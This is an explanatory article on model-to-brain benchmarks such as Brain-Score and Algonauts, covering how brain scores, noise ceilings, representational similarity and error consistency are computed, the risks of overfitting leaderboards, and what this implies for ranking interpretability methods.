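# Model-to-brain benchmarks such as Brain-Score and Algonauts, and what they imply for interpretability leaderboards

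## What it means to score a network against a brain

A model-to-brain benchmark is a public test that scores artificial neural networks on how well their internal activity predicts activity recorded from a brain. The two best known are Brain-Score, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators opened in 2018, and the Algonauts Project, a series of prediction contests. Each publishes a leaderboard, a ranking of submissions by score. Neuroscientists use these rankings to choose among rival models of the brain, but they disagree about how much a high score shows. The disagreement now matters outside neuroscience, because researchers who try to explain how AI systems work internally have begun to rank their own methods in a similar way.

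### Activations, brain areas and recordings

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units' outputs for a given input, such as a photograph of a chair, are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers, such as the names of the objects in the pictures. Most vision models of the 2010s were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same small filters to every part of the image.

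Most of the early work compares networks with the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. Its main stages are V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular orientations. Activity in IT carries an object's identity even when its position, size or angle changes, and V4, which supplies most of IT's cortical input, falls somewhere between. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared V4 and IT by training simple classifiers to name object categories from recorded activity alone. Classifiers that used IT activity performed about as well as human viewers, however much the objects varied in position, size and angle. Those that used V4 activity did so only when this variation was small, and performed much worse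 than humans when it was large.

Researchers obtain the brain data in two main ways. In macaque monkeys, they implant arrays of fine electrodes and count spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, in two animals, while showing them 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Each image stayed up for a tenth of a second, and each site's response was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but each measurement pools a great many neurons in a small block of tissue called a voxel, and the blood signal lags by seconds. Schrimpf, Kubilius and the other founders of Brain-Score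 made the case for it in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020). They explained that they began with electrode data because they considered it the least filtered and most direct.

*How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, describes how to compare the two. The experimenter shows the same images to the network and to an animal or person, and records the responses in two tables. Each row in both tables is an image. The columns are units in the network's table and electrode sites or voxels in the brain's. The tables have different numbers of columns, and nobody knows in advance which unit should go with which neuron, so the experimenter fits a mapping, usually a linear regression, that predicts each brain column from a weighted sum of the network's columns. The network together with its mapping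 is an encoding model. Its neural predictivity is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on images that weren't used to fit the mapping.

### The 2014 finding

Before 2014, models of V1 could predict the responses of single neurons to new images reasonably well, but models of V4 and IT could not. Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small convolutional networks, each defined by 57 settings such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. They drew 2,016 at random, selected 2,043 for skill at sorting objects into categories, and selected 1,876 for their fit to IT. In every group, the networks that sorted objects better also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for sorting objects, even though that selection used no neural data. The best networks selected for sorting objects predicted IT as well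 as those selected for their fit to IT.

They then built a larger, four-layer network and tuned it for object recognition on a separate set of images, with different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, meaning the image-to-image variation in a typical site's responses after allowing for noise. The best earlier models accounted for about half as much. The network's next-to-last layer was the best match for V4, at 51.7 per cent. As a control, they tested an imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category. It predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did, so knowing the categories was not enough to produce the fit.

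Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also reached a similar conclusion that year, using fMRI and a method that compares which images produce similar responses in each system. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, said in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* that she found the degree of similarity astonishing, since a computer program and a brain did not have to reach similar solutions.

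How closely the network of Yamins and colleagues matched IT depended on the measure. It left half of the explainable variance at single sites unexplained. But when they compared the overall pattern of similarity among images, the model's predicted population responses came close to the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. The match between layers and brain areas also now seems weaker evidence that a network needs the brain's order of stages to predict its responses. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human fMRI data from V1 to V4 and obtained representations without that hierarchy.

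### Why a field wants a common yardstick

A year before the 2014 paper, the same MIT laboratory released images, analysis tools and recordings from V4 and IT for a shared test. In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) hoped these would become a "rallying point". Their benchmark measured how easily objects could be sorted into categories from a given set of activations or neural responses. A network could beat the brain on that test, and one network did on the harder images. When the test is instead to predict IT responses, no network can surpass the brain, because the brain's own responses are the standard.

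The number of networks proposed as models of the brain grew after 2014. Schrimpf and colleagues counted dozens that could rival primates at recognising objects, and asked how to tell which best captured the brain. A modeller with a new network had to decide which experiments mattered, obtain the recordings from the laboratories that held them, and reconstruct each analysis closely enough for a fair comparison with earlier models. According to Schrimpf and colleagues, most modellers sensibly avoided this work and defined narrower problems of their own. The results did not build on one another because no two groups had measured the same thing.

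Machine learning researchers had faced this difficulty decades earlier. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern benchmark to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA had tired of grand promises from the AI researchers it funded and needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. DARPA's Common Task Framework gave everyone the same problem and the same public data for building a solution, then tested the solutions on unseen data. A benchmark of this type has a defined prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard.

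When a benchmark tests every network on the same images with the same scoring rule, a difference in score reflects the networks and not the habits of the laboratories that tested them. Neuroscientists can also reuse a recording from one experiment to test models that did not exist when it was made. Schrimpf and colleagues let experimenters keep their data private while the Brain-Score platform runs models against it. A history of scores also shows modellers which changes helped. The annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had driven computer vision forward, and the founders hoped Brain-Score would do the same for models of the brain.

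ImageNet's record gives that hope some support. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concedes nearly every complaint against benchmarks but points out that they worked anyway. When researchers later trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on a deliberately different and noisy dataset, the designs ranked in the same order, though their accuracies did not carry over. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's rankings are what transfer to other settings. This helps anyone who wants to know which of two networks is better, but it is less useful to a neuroscientist who wants to know whether either is a good model of IT.

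Developers of interpretability methods face a similar problem. These methods are used to find out what a network's internal parts represent or compute, for example by reading information out of its activations or by disabling some units and observing what changes. The findings can mislead. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, told The Transmitter that her team had found units that fired only for certain objects, then learned by tracing the flow of information that these units had nothing to do with the network's ability to identify things. Several methods may also give different but equally plausible accounts of the same network, and a shared test, of the kind that now exists for locating circuits, could help researchers choose between those accounts.

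### Overfitting the test and having the wrong test

Any measure that people compete on is subject to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that the original regularity may be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, can therefore track its goal well until people start optimizing for it.

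The harm done by chasing a benchmark score depends on how the score differs from the goal it stands for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Suppose a score is a submission's true quality plus some error. If very large errors are vanishingly rare, the top scorers will mostly be good submissions. If large errors are common enough, the very top of the ranking will fill up with submissions that rank there because of the error.

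Two different failures travel under Goodhart's name, and they call for different remedies. One is overfitting the test: a submission suits the particular data behind the leaderboard, and its advantage disappears elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the exact form. A benchmark reports the average error of a model *f* over the *n* items in its evaluation set,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right),$$

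where *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average that *f* would show over endless fresh items from the same source. The reported figure is a sound estimate of the expected one only if the evaluation set is large enough, if its items are independent draws from that source, and if the model does not depend on them. Competition undermines the last condition. As Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains, a team that alters its model after seeing a leaderboard score has let the test data influence the model, even if it never saw the data themselves. Some alterations raise the score by luck. The team keeps those, tries again, and the public score climbs while the model gets no better.

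*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large urban US school district that published its schools' test results and had switched to a new test four years earlier. By 1990 the median school's third-graders scored 4.3 in mathematics on the new test, where 3.7 is the national average for that time of year. The researchers then gave the old test, which was also conventional multiple-choice, to 840 pupils in 36 of the schools. On comparable norms the median school scored 3.7, about six school months lower. The pupils had not simply memorised answers, since a parallel version of the new test, with fresh questions, produced scores within a month of the official ones. Their preparation carried over to new questions of the same kind, but less well to a different test of the same subject. An encoding model could likewise predict responses to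 new photographs much like those used to fit it, but miss badly on line drawings. An out-of-distribution test, which uses stimuli of a different kind, is meant to catch this failure.

Using the wrong test is a separate problem. Someone who does well on a written driving exam will very probably do well on another with all new questions, however closely the examiners guard the papers. The score generalises, but it is little evidence that the person can steer a car through traffic, and adding questions would only measure knowledge of the rules more precisely. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, uses a term from psychology, construct validity, for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim that people base on it. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. This can happen without cheating, though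 competition makes it worse by rewarding changes that raise the score without serving the goal.

Schrimpf and colleagues anticipated overfitting. They proposed limiting how often a team could see its score, testing each fit on held-out data, and continuing to add benchmarks. If a model fit enough of them and also did well on the newest, they were content to say that it had "overfit" the whole domain, which would amount to success. That answer is persuasive as long as the benchmarks together measure the right thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the step from score to claim as an inference that needs its own assumptions. A brain score measures how well a network's activations, passed through a fitted mapping, predict recorded responses. People usually want to conclude that the network represents or computes things as the ventral stream does. That conclusion assumes that a network that worked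 quite differently could not have predicted the responses as well. How safe this assumption is depends a good deal on which transformations the mapping allows.

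## How a brain score is calculated

Brain-Score's MajajHong2015 benchmark for IT allows only linear mappings, limited to 25 components. It uses macaque recordings that Majaj, Hong and colleagues published in 2015. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) describes the full image set as 5,760 greyscale images of 64 computer-modelled objects from eight categories, in varying positions, sizes and poses. The macaques typically saw each image about 50 times.

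*Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes the full calculation for 3,200 of these images and 168 recording sites in IT. The Brain-Score team's *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports the same 168 sites but 2,560 images. The image counts add up to 5,760, so the papers probably used complementary parts of the set.

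### From activations to a score

The calculation starts from a table of activations and a table of recorded responses. The activations come from the single layer that the researcher has committed to as the network's counterpart of IT. The responses are those of the 168 sites to the same 3,200 images, averaged over repeats.

A layer may have tens of thousands of units, far more than there are images, so an ordinary regression could fit the recorded responses exactly, including their noise, and would then predict responses to new images badly. Brain-Score therefore reduces the activations in two steps. Principal component analysis first compresses them to 1,000 components, the directions along which they vary most from image to image. This step speeds up the computation and doesn't use the brain data. Partial-least-squares regression then finds weighted sums of the activations that vary as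 closely as possible with the recorded responses. It keeps 25 of these sums, so the prediction for each site is based on 25 numbers per image, regardless of the network's size.

To test the mapping on images not used to fit it, the researcher splits the 3,200 images into ten folds of 320. The researcher fits the regression on nine folds (2,880 images), uses it to predict the responses to the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The 2019 paper stratifies the split by object, so every fold contains pictures of every object. A held-out image therefore shows a new view, on a new background, of an object that also appears in the training images. Accurate predictions for such images are weaker evidence of generalisation than accurate predictions for unfamiliar objects would be.

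For each site *j* and each fold *f*, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses, takes the median over the 168 sites, averages the ten medians and divides by the noise ceiling *c*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\operatorname*{median}_{j}\; r_{j,f}, \qquad r_{j,f} = \operatorname{corr}\left(\hat{y}_{j,f},\, y_{j,f}\right)$$

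Here *y* is the recorded responses, *ŷ* is the predicted responses, and *c* is 0.82. If the ten medians average 0.55, the score is 0.55 / 0.82 = 0.67.

The score discards some information. Doubling all the predictions or shifting them by a constant leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged, so a mapping can get a site's firing rates badly wrong without penalty as long as its predictions rise and fall with the recorded rates. The median hides the spread across sites. A network that predicted 85 sites at 0.55 and the other 83 at zero would receive the same score as one that predicted all 168 at 0.55, though the second is clearly the better model of IT.

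Scores from this benchmark are reported on two scales, either as the ratio above or as its square. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation page defines a score of 1 as a match to the data at ceiling level, which fits both scales. The sample output in Brain-Score's code repository shows a raw correlation of 0.2255, a ceiling of 0.8158 and a final score of 0.0764, which is the square of the ratio of the first two (0.276). Squaring turns a correlation into a share of variance explained, and it would turn the 0.67 in the worked case into 0.45. Huang and colleagues report unsquared scores, including those of a network whose IT score they raised and lowered while its outputs barely changed. Their scores have to be converted before they are compared with squared ones.

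The same procedure, applied to other recordings, gives scores for the earlier areas. Public benchmarks use 102 neurons for V1, 103 for V2 and 88 for V4, according to *brainscore vision*, the documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator, a tool that simulates brain responses.

### Where the noise ceiling comes from

A neuron's response to the same picture varies each time the picture is shown. Some of the variation in a recording therefore has nothing to do with the image, and a model given only the image can't predict it. This limits how high the model can score. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a blog post by a former graduate student in a visual neuroscience laboratory, derives this limit, called the noise ceiling, for scores that are correlations.

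Suppose that a site's response to an image is a repeatable signal plus noise. Across images the signal has variance *s*. On a single presentation the noise has variance *e*, and it is independent from one presentation to the next. Averaging over *n* repeats leaves the signal alone and cuts the noise variance to *e*/*n*, so the averaged responses have total variance *s* + *e*/*n*. The best possible model predicts the signal itself. Because the noise is unrelated to the signal, the covariance between this ideal prediction and the data is just *s*. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

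$$c = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s}\,\sqrt{s + e/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{s + e/n}}$$

More repeats raise the ceiling, quickly at first and then slowly. With *s* = 1 and *e* = 4, so that a single presentation contains four times as much noise as signal, the values are:

| Repeats per image | Noise variance left after averaging | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
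| 50 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

Brain-Score divides by the ceiling so that a model doesn't score higher just because it was tested on cleaner recordings. A model's predictions covary only with the signal in the data, so its expected raw correlation is its correlation with the signal multiplied by the ceiling, *c*. A model that correlates 0.70 with the signal would have a raw score of 0.49 with four repeats and 0.64 with twenty. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.70 in both cases.

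### Estimating a ceiling that nobody can observe

An experimenter records only the sum of signal and noise, and has to estimate *s* and *e* from the way repeated presentations agree. The usual procedure is to divide each image's repeats at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. Call this correlation *r*. It understates the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only half the repeats and so twice the noise variance. In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who were studying mental tests, published a correction for this problem. It gives the full data's reliability, the share of their variance that is signal, as 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of that share:

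$$\hat{c} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1 + r}}$$

With twenty repeats in the example above, each half averages ten presentations and *r* is 1/1.4, or 0.71. The correction raises this to 0.83, and the square root is 0.91, which matches the table. In practice, the experimenter repeats the random split many times and averages the results. According to the blog post, the estimate is biased in small samples and can behave badly when *r* is near zero or negative. The blogger's laboratory relied on the formula for datasets of a few hundred images with about 50 repeats each.

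*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often mistake split-half reliability for the highest possible correlation. Reliability is the limit on the variance a model can explain, and the limit on the correlation is its square root. The reliability is always smaller than its square root, so dividing a correlation by it inflates the score.

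This may affect MajajHong2015. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) describes the ceiling in the standard Brain-Score procedure as a split-half correlation with the Spearman-Brown correction. If 0.82 is that corrected correlation, with no square root taken, the highest reachable correlation is √0.82, or 0.91, and the score in the worked case drops from 0.67 to 0.61. The networks would stay in the same order, since every raw score is divided by the same number, but all of them would be further from a perfect match than their published scores indicate.

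Maier and colleagues, including Brain-Score co-founder Martin Schrimpf, then examined how accurate the common estimators are in general. They derived formulas for the expected behaviour of four estimators and a geometric account of a fifth. They also ran the estimators on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known, and compared the results with three real datasets. In the first, one participant saw 100 images repeatedly across twelve fMRI sessions. In the second, one participant saw 200 images 80 times each during EEG recording. In the third, 16 people watched a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock* in a scanner.

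The accuracy of the split-half ceiling depends on whether every presentation of an image evokes the same underlying response, with only the noise differing. Responses may also change systematically because they come from different people, because electrodes moved between sessions or because an image has become familiar. For example, if a site favours faces on Monday and chairs on Tuesday, the averages from the two days disagree, and the split-half formula counts all of the disagreement as noise. A model could in principle predict the average of the two days, so the true ceiling is higher than the formula's result.

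| Estimator | If the underlying response never changes | If it differs between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of two halves, corrected | Accurate when all repeats are equally noisy | Too low, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/*n* |
| Total variance minus the noise variance measured across repeats | Accurate | Too low, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/*n* |
| One recording against the average of the others | Too low, but approaches the true value | Too low however many recordings there are |
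| One recording against an average that includes it | Too high in most cases, but approaches the true value | Too low once there are enough recordings |
| One recording predicted from the others by regression, then extrapolated | Too low in practice | Too low in practice |

The first two estimators apply when researchers average over repeats, as they do for MajajHong2015. The other three are for experiments with a single long recording per person, such as one made during a film or story. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced the last one in 2021 for use in Brain-Score. Maier and colleagues attribute its shortfall to a regression that overfits when recordings are short relative to the number of predictors, and to an extrapolation curve that levels off too early. They suggest this may explain why researchers often report encoding models that score above the ceiling, which should be impossible.

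Overestimates are rarer. When a site has a weak signal and the experiment has few images, the first two estimators tend to overestimate, because researchers set negative estimates to zero but don't correct those that are too high by chance. Noise shared between repeats, such as slow scanner drift, raises all five estimates.

The raw score is divided by the ceiling, so underestimating the ceiling makes the normalised score too high. A raw score of 0.55 is 61 per cent of a true ceiling of 0.90, but 79 per cent of an estimated ceiling of 0.70. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. Its lower end is the raw score, which would be correct if the ceiling were 1, and its upper end is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For the worked case, the interval is 0.55 to 0.67.

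Two networks tested on the same sites share the same unknown ceiling, so their order on one benchmark is fairly reliable. Comparisons between a V4 score and an IT score are less reliable because the two ceilings may be wrong by different amounts. Claims about how much of IT remains unexplained are also less reliable. The 1/*n* shortfall should be small for MajajHong2015, which has about 50 repeats, though Maier and colleagues did not test recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain. Even an accurate ceiling measures only how well a recording can be predicted given its own noise, and the similarity between two brains is typically lower, according to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025).

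### Comparing similarities instead of responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used in 2014, needs no fitted mapping in its basic form. The researcher treats the responses to each image as a list of numbers, one per unit or voxel. For every pair of images, the researcher measures how much the two lists differ, commonly as one minus their correlation. The results fill a square table with a row and a column for each image. The researcher makes one table from the network's responses and another from the brain's, and the score is the correlation between their entries.

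If a chair and a stool evoke similar patterns in IT while a face evokes a very different one, a network does well when its own responses to the three images show the same similarities and differences. No single unit has to behave like any single neuron, and the two systems can have different numbers of them. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) applied the method to human IT with 62 images, which give 1,891 pairs. Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Even with this many pairs, a few unusual pictures can change the result considerably, because each image appears in 61 of them.

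RSA and regression can score the same layer differently. Regression can pick out 25 useful combinations of units and ignore the rest of the layer's activity, whereas basic RSA includes every unit. A layer in which IT-like activity makes up a small part of the total can therefore score well under regression and poorly under RSA. Which result is fairer depends on the claim being tested. Regression is the natural choice for testing whether the information in IT can be read out of the network. It is less suitable for testing whether the network organises images as IT does, because the fitted weights may produce part of the similarity.

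### Comparing mistakes

Brain-Score also ranks networks by their behaviour. One of its behavioural measures, error consistency, concerns whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the formula, which is a standard measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

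$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement is the share of images that both observers got right or both got wrong. The expected agreement is the share on which two unrelated observers with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If a person and a network are each right on 80 per cent of images, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Klein and colleagues prove that when the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement.

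The measure is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If a person is right on 75 per cent of images and a network on 95 per cent, they can agree on at most 80 per cent, and only if the person also gets wrong every image the network does. Chance agreement is 72.5 per cent, so kappa cannot exceed 0.27. A network that makes no errors scores zero, whatever the person's answers. Networks can therefore look less human simply because they are more accurate than people. To avoid this, Klein and colleagues advise experimenters comparing networks of different accuracies to choose images that people get right about half the time.

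The human data come from a 2021 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which typically four to six people sorted distorted photographs into sixteen categories. The experiment used 17 kinds of distortion, most at several strengths, with 160 to 640 images in each condition. Brain-Score divides a network's error consistency in each condition by the error consistency between people, which serves as the ceiling.

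Until 2025 researchers usually published these figures without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the experiment, allowing repeats, until the sample was as large as the original, then recomputed the score, and they did this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting scores form the interval. In simulations with 400 images, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks that Geirhos and colleagues had reported.

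Klein and colleagues reanalysed the original experiment's 52 networks and upheld its main conclusion that people agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people. But every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Among the 30 networks with the highest error consistency on Brain-Score, which they analysed next, a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, came first. The intervals were so wide that any of the other nine networks in the top ten could have been second.

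These Brain-Score intervals are approximate. Nobody had stored the networks' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them and instead simulated answers consistent with the published scores. They describe their assumptions as mild and the intervals as conservative. A modeller can still trust the leaderboard on this measure to separate a strong network from a much weaker one, but a move from seventh place to third may be luck. For experiments meant to tell networks apart, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at an accuracy of around 75 per cent.

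The uncertainty also affects the overall ranking, because Brain-Score's overall vision score is the plain average of a neural score and a behavioural score. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 networks on 69 measures and found that the correlation between measures was weak, averaging 0.198. Behavioural scores also reached higher values and varied more than neural scores, so they dominated the average. They accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in overall scores, while neural scores accounted for 33 per cent. The two networks then at the top of the overall leaderboard ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores alone.

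## The Brain-Score platform and what was built on it

Brain-Score's founders considered any weighting of the benchmarks arbitrary, but they published an overall score to reward networks that did well on all of them at once. Schrimpf and colleagues called the field's habit of modelling one brain area or task at a time "divide and conquer later". They did not think any of this work was wrong, but they compared it to several people each feeling one part of an elephant.

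Other neuroscientists thought it was too early for a unified model because the field had not yet worked out the building blocks. Schrimpf and colleagues replied that nobody could know whether the existing ideas were sufficient until someone combined them in a working model and tested it against many experiments. They also argued that such a model need not be simple or easy to explain, since accurate description has often come before theory, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion came before Newton's physics. An accurate simulation would also be useful before anyone understood it, for example to work out which patterns of electrical stimulation would make a blind person see a given shape.

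This argument is strongest when people need only prediction, and weaker when they want an explanation. Kepler's laws were short and definite enough for Newton to explain, but a network with tens of millions of weights is nearly as hard to study as the brain tissue it models.

The founders set three rules to keep the entrants recognisable as models of the brain. A model must take in images or films, as the eye does, rather than descriptions of them. It must consist of neuron-like parts, and its developers must state which parts correspond to which brain areas. It must also be able to attempt the tasks the experimental subjects performed.

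### How a network gets its rank

Brain-Score's *BrainModel interface* describes a small set of commands that a benchmark can send to any network, so an experimenter can write a benchmark without knowing how any particular network works. One command starts recording from V1, V2, V4 or IT in a given time window. Another starts a task, such as naming the object in a picture or finding the odd one out of three. A third presents the images, and the model returns recordings or answers. Each model also specifies how many degrees of the visual field its input covers, so that the benchmark can match the size at which the animal saw the picture.

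Computer vision networks have no parts labelled V4 or IT, so Brain-Score's software assigns them. These networks are termed base models in the submission template in the platform's older code repository. For each brain area, the software scores the network's layers on public recordings and picks the layer that predicts best. The founders' second rule is therefore less demanding than it sounds, since a developer can submit an ordinary photo classifier and leave the choice of layers to the software.

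According to Brain-Score's *Developer Clarifications*, the platform uses public recordings to choose a model's best layer and private recordings for the score. The separation matters because choosing the best of many layers is a form of fitting, so part of the winning layer's lead on the public recordings may be luck.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) chose layers and computed scores on the same public data for more than 600 networks, then checked the results on Brain-Score's private data. The two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly, which is good evidence that choosing layers on the test data did not distort the networks' ranking. It is weaker evidence against overfitting in general, because the private data were held-back parts of the same datasets.

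Developers can run the public benchmarks on their own computers, but they have to submit a model to have it scored on all the benchmarks. According to Brain-Score's *Submission System*, they upload a zip file to the website or propose the addition on GitHub. If the code passes automatic tests, the software merges it into the public codebase, and a computing cluster at MIT scores the model. For example, one user's upload automatically created a request in Brain-Score's repository to add EVA-02, a computer vision network.

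Under the older system, whose template Brain-Score archived in January 2024, scores stayed private until the submitter agreed to publish them. A team could have submitted several variants and published only the highest score, even if it was due to chance. According to the current documentation, the platform does not yet support private code, so other researchers can inspect and reuse what a team submits.

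When an experimenter adds a benchmark, the platform can also score existing models on it. A network from 2019 can be compared with recordings made after it was finished, without any further work by its designers.

The platform then ranks the models by their average score. The founders began by weighting all benchmarks equally and suggested that they might later average within each brain area first, so that areas with more benchmarks would not count for more. By 2024 the platform gave neural and behavioural scores half the weight each. Ahlert and colleagues note that it also displayed engineering measures such as ImageNet accuracy but left them out of the ranking.

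Much depends on such choices. In an invented example, three networks have scores on V4, IT and behavioural benchmarks, and an experimenter later adds a V1 benchmark.

| Network | V4 | IT | Behaviour | V1 (added later) | Mean of the first three | Half neural, half behavioural, without V1 | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
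| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.49 | **0.53** | 0.46 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 | **0.51** |

The same networks rank differently depending on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. Network A leads when the original three benchmarks count equally, network B leads when behaviour makes up half of the total, and network C leads when the V1 benchmark is added and all four count equally.

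Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives on the real leaderboard. In one, they rescaled every measure to the same mean and spread before averaging, and the new ranking correlated 0.92 with the official one. In the other, they ranked the networks on each measure separately and averaged the ranks, and the correlation was 0.47. They did not consider the changes dramatic, but warned that such changes could matter a great deal to anyone who correlates brain-likeness with some other property. However, rescaling makes a network's score depend on which other networks people have submitted, and ranking discards the size of the differences between scores.

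They also raised the question of whether a network's IT score should count for less if it predicts V1 and V2 badly, which would suggest that it reaches the right result in the wrong way. Averaging the scores can't settle this, because the answer depends on what a user wants from a model of the brain. Someone studying how the ventral stream works has to care about V1, while someone designing an implant for IT may not.

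### From six benchmarks to more than a hundred

In 2020 Schrimpf and colleagues had six scored benchmarks online and 23 more in preparation. They said they had hoped to be further along, and most of the delay came from designing the common interface and the automatic scoring. Ahlert and colleagues counted 51 measures in 2024 and analysed up to 241 models, though only 95 of these had a complete set of scores. Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*, a listing of open-source projects that recorded an update in June 2026, puts the number of benchmarks at more than 100. The collection has clearly grown, although these counts don't all use the same unit, since one experiment can supply several benchmarks.

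A new plugin system made it easier for outsiders to contribute. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, each dataset, scoring rule, benchmark or model is a separate module that a researcher can add without changing the rest. Version 2.0 also added a section for language. The founders had said in 2020 that a domain would be ready for Brain-Score's approach once it had clearly defined inputs and behaviour, reasonably well-established brain areas, enough data and at least a first working model. Language models met the last condition. Brain-Score's *New Model Tutorial* explains that the language interface has three central commands, which set a model up to perform a task, to give neural recordings and to read text.

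The platform's first competition, in 2022, rewarded models. Models from that round already predicted the existing benchmarks reasonably well, so for the second competition Brain-Score (2024) offered prizes for benchmarks on which the leading models failed. Such prizes give a leaderboard some protection against complacency, provided that experimenters take up the offer and the new benchmarks test something that the old ones missed.

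Neither of the two networks at the top of the vision leaderboard in 2024 was built to model the brain. One was a convolutional vision transformer, which adds convolutional filters to a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. The other was a version of ResNeXt, a convolutional network that Mahajan and colleagues trained in 2018 to see how far computer vision could get with very large collections of loosely labelled images.

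### Networks built with the scores in view

*Brain-Score* (2018), the platform's first paper, reported that networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also had higher brain scores. This extended the 2014 result of Yamins and colleagues to a wider range of networks. But the relationship weakened once accuracy reached about 70 per cent, counting only a network's first guess, and some smaller networks had higher brain scores than many of the best classifiers. The founders concluded that better classification would no longer be enough and that modellers would need guidance from neuroscience.

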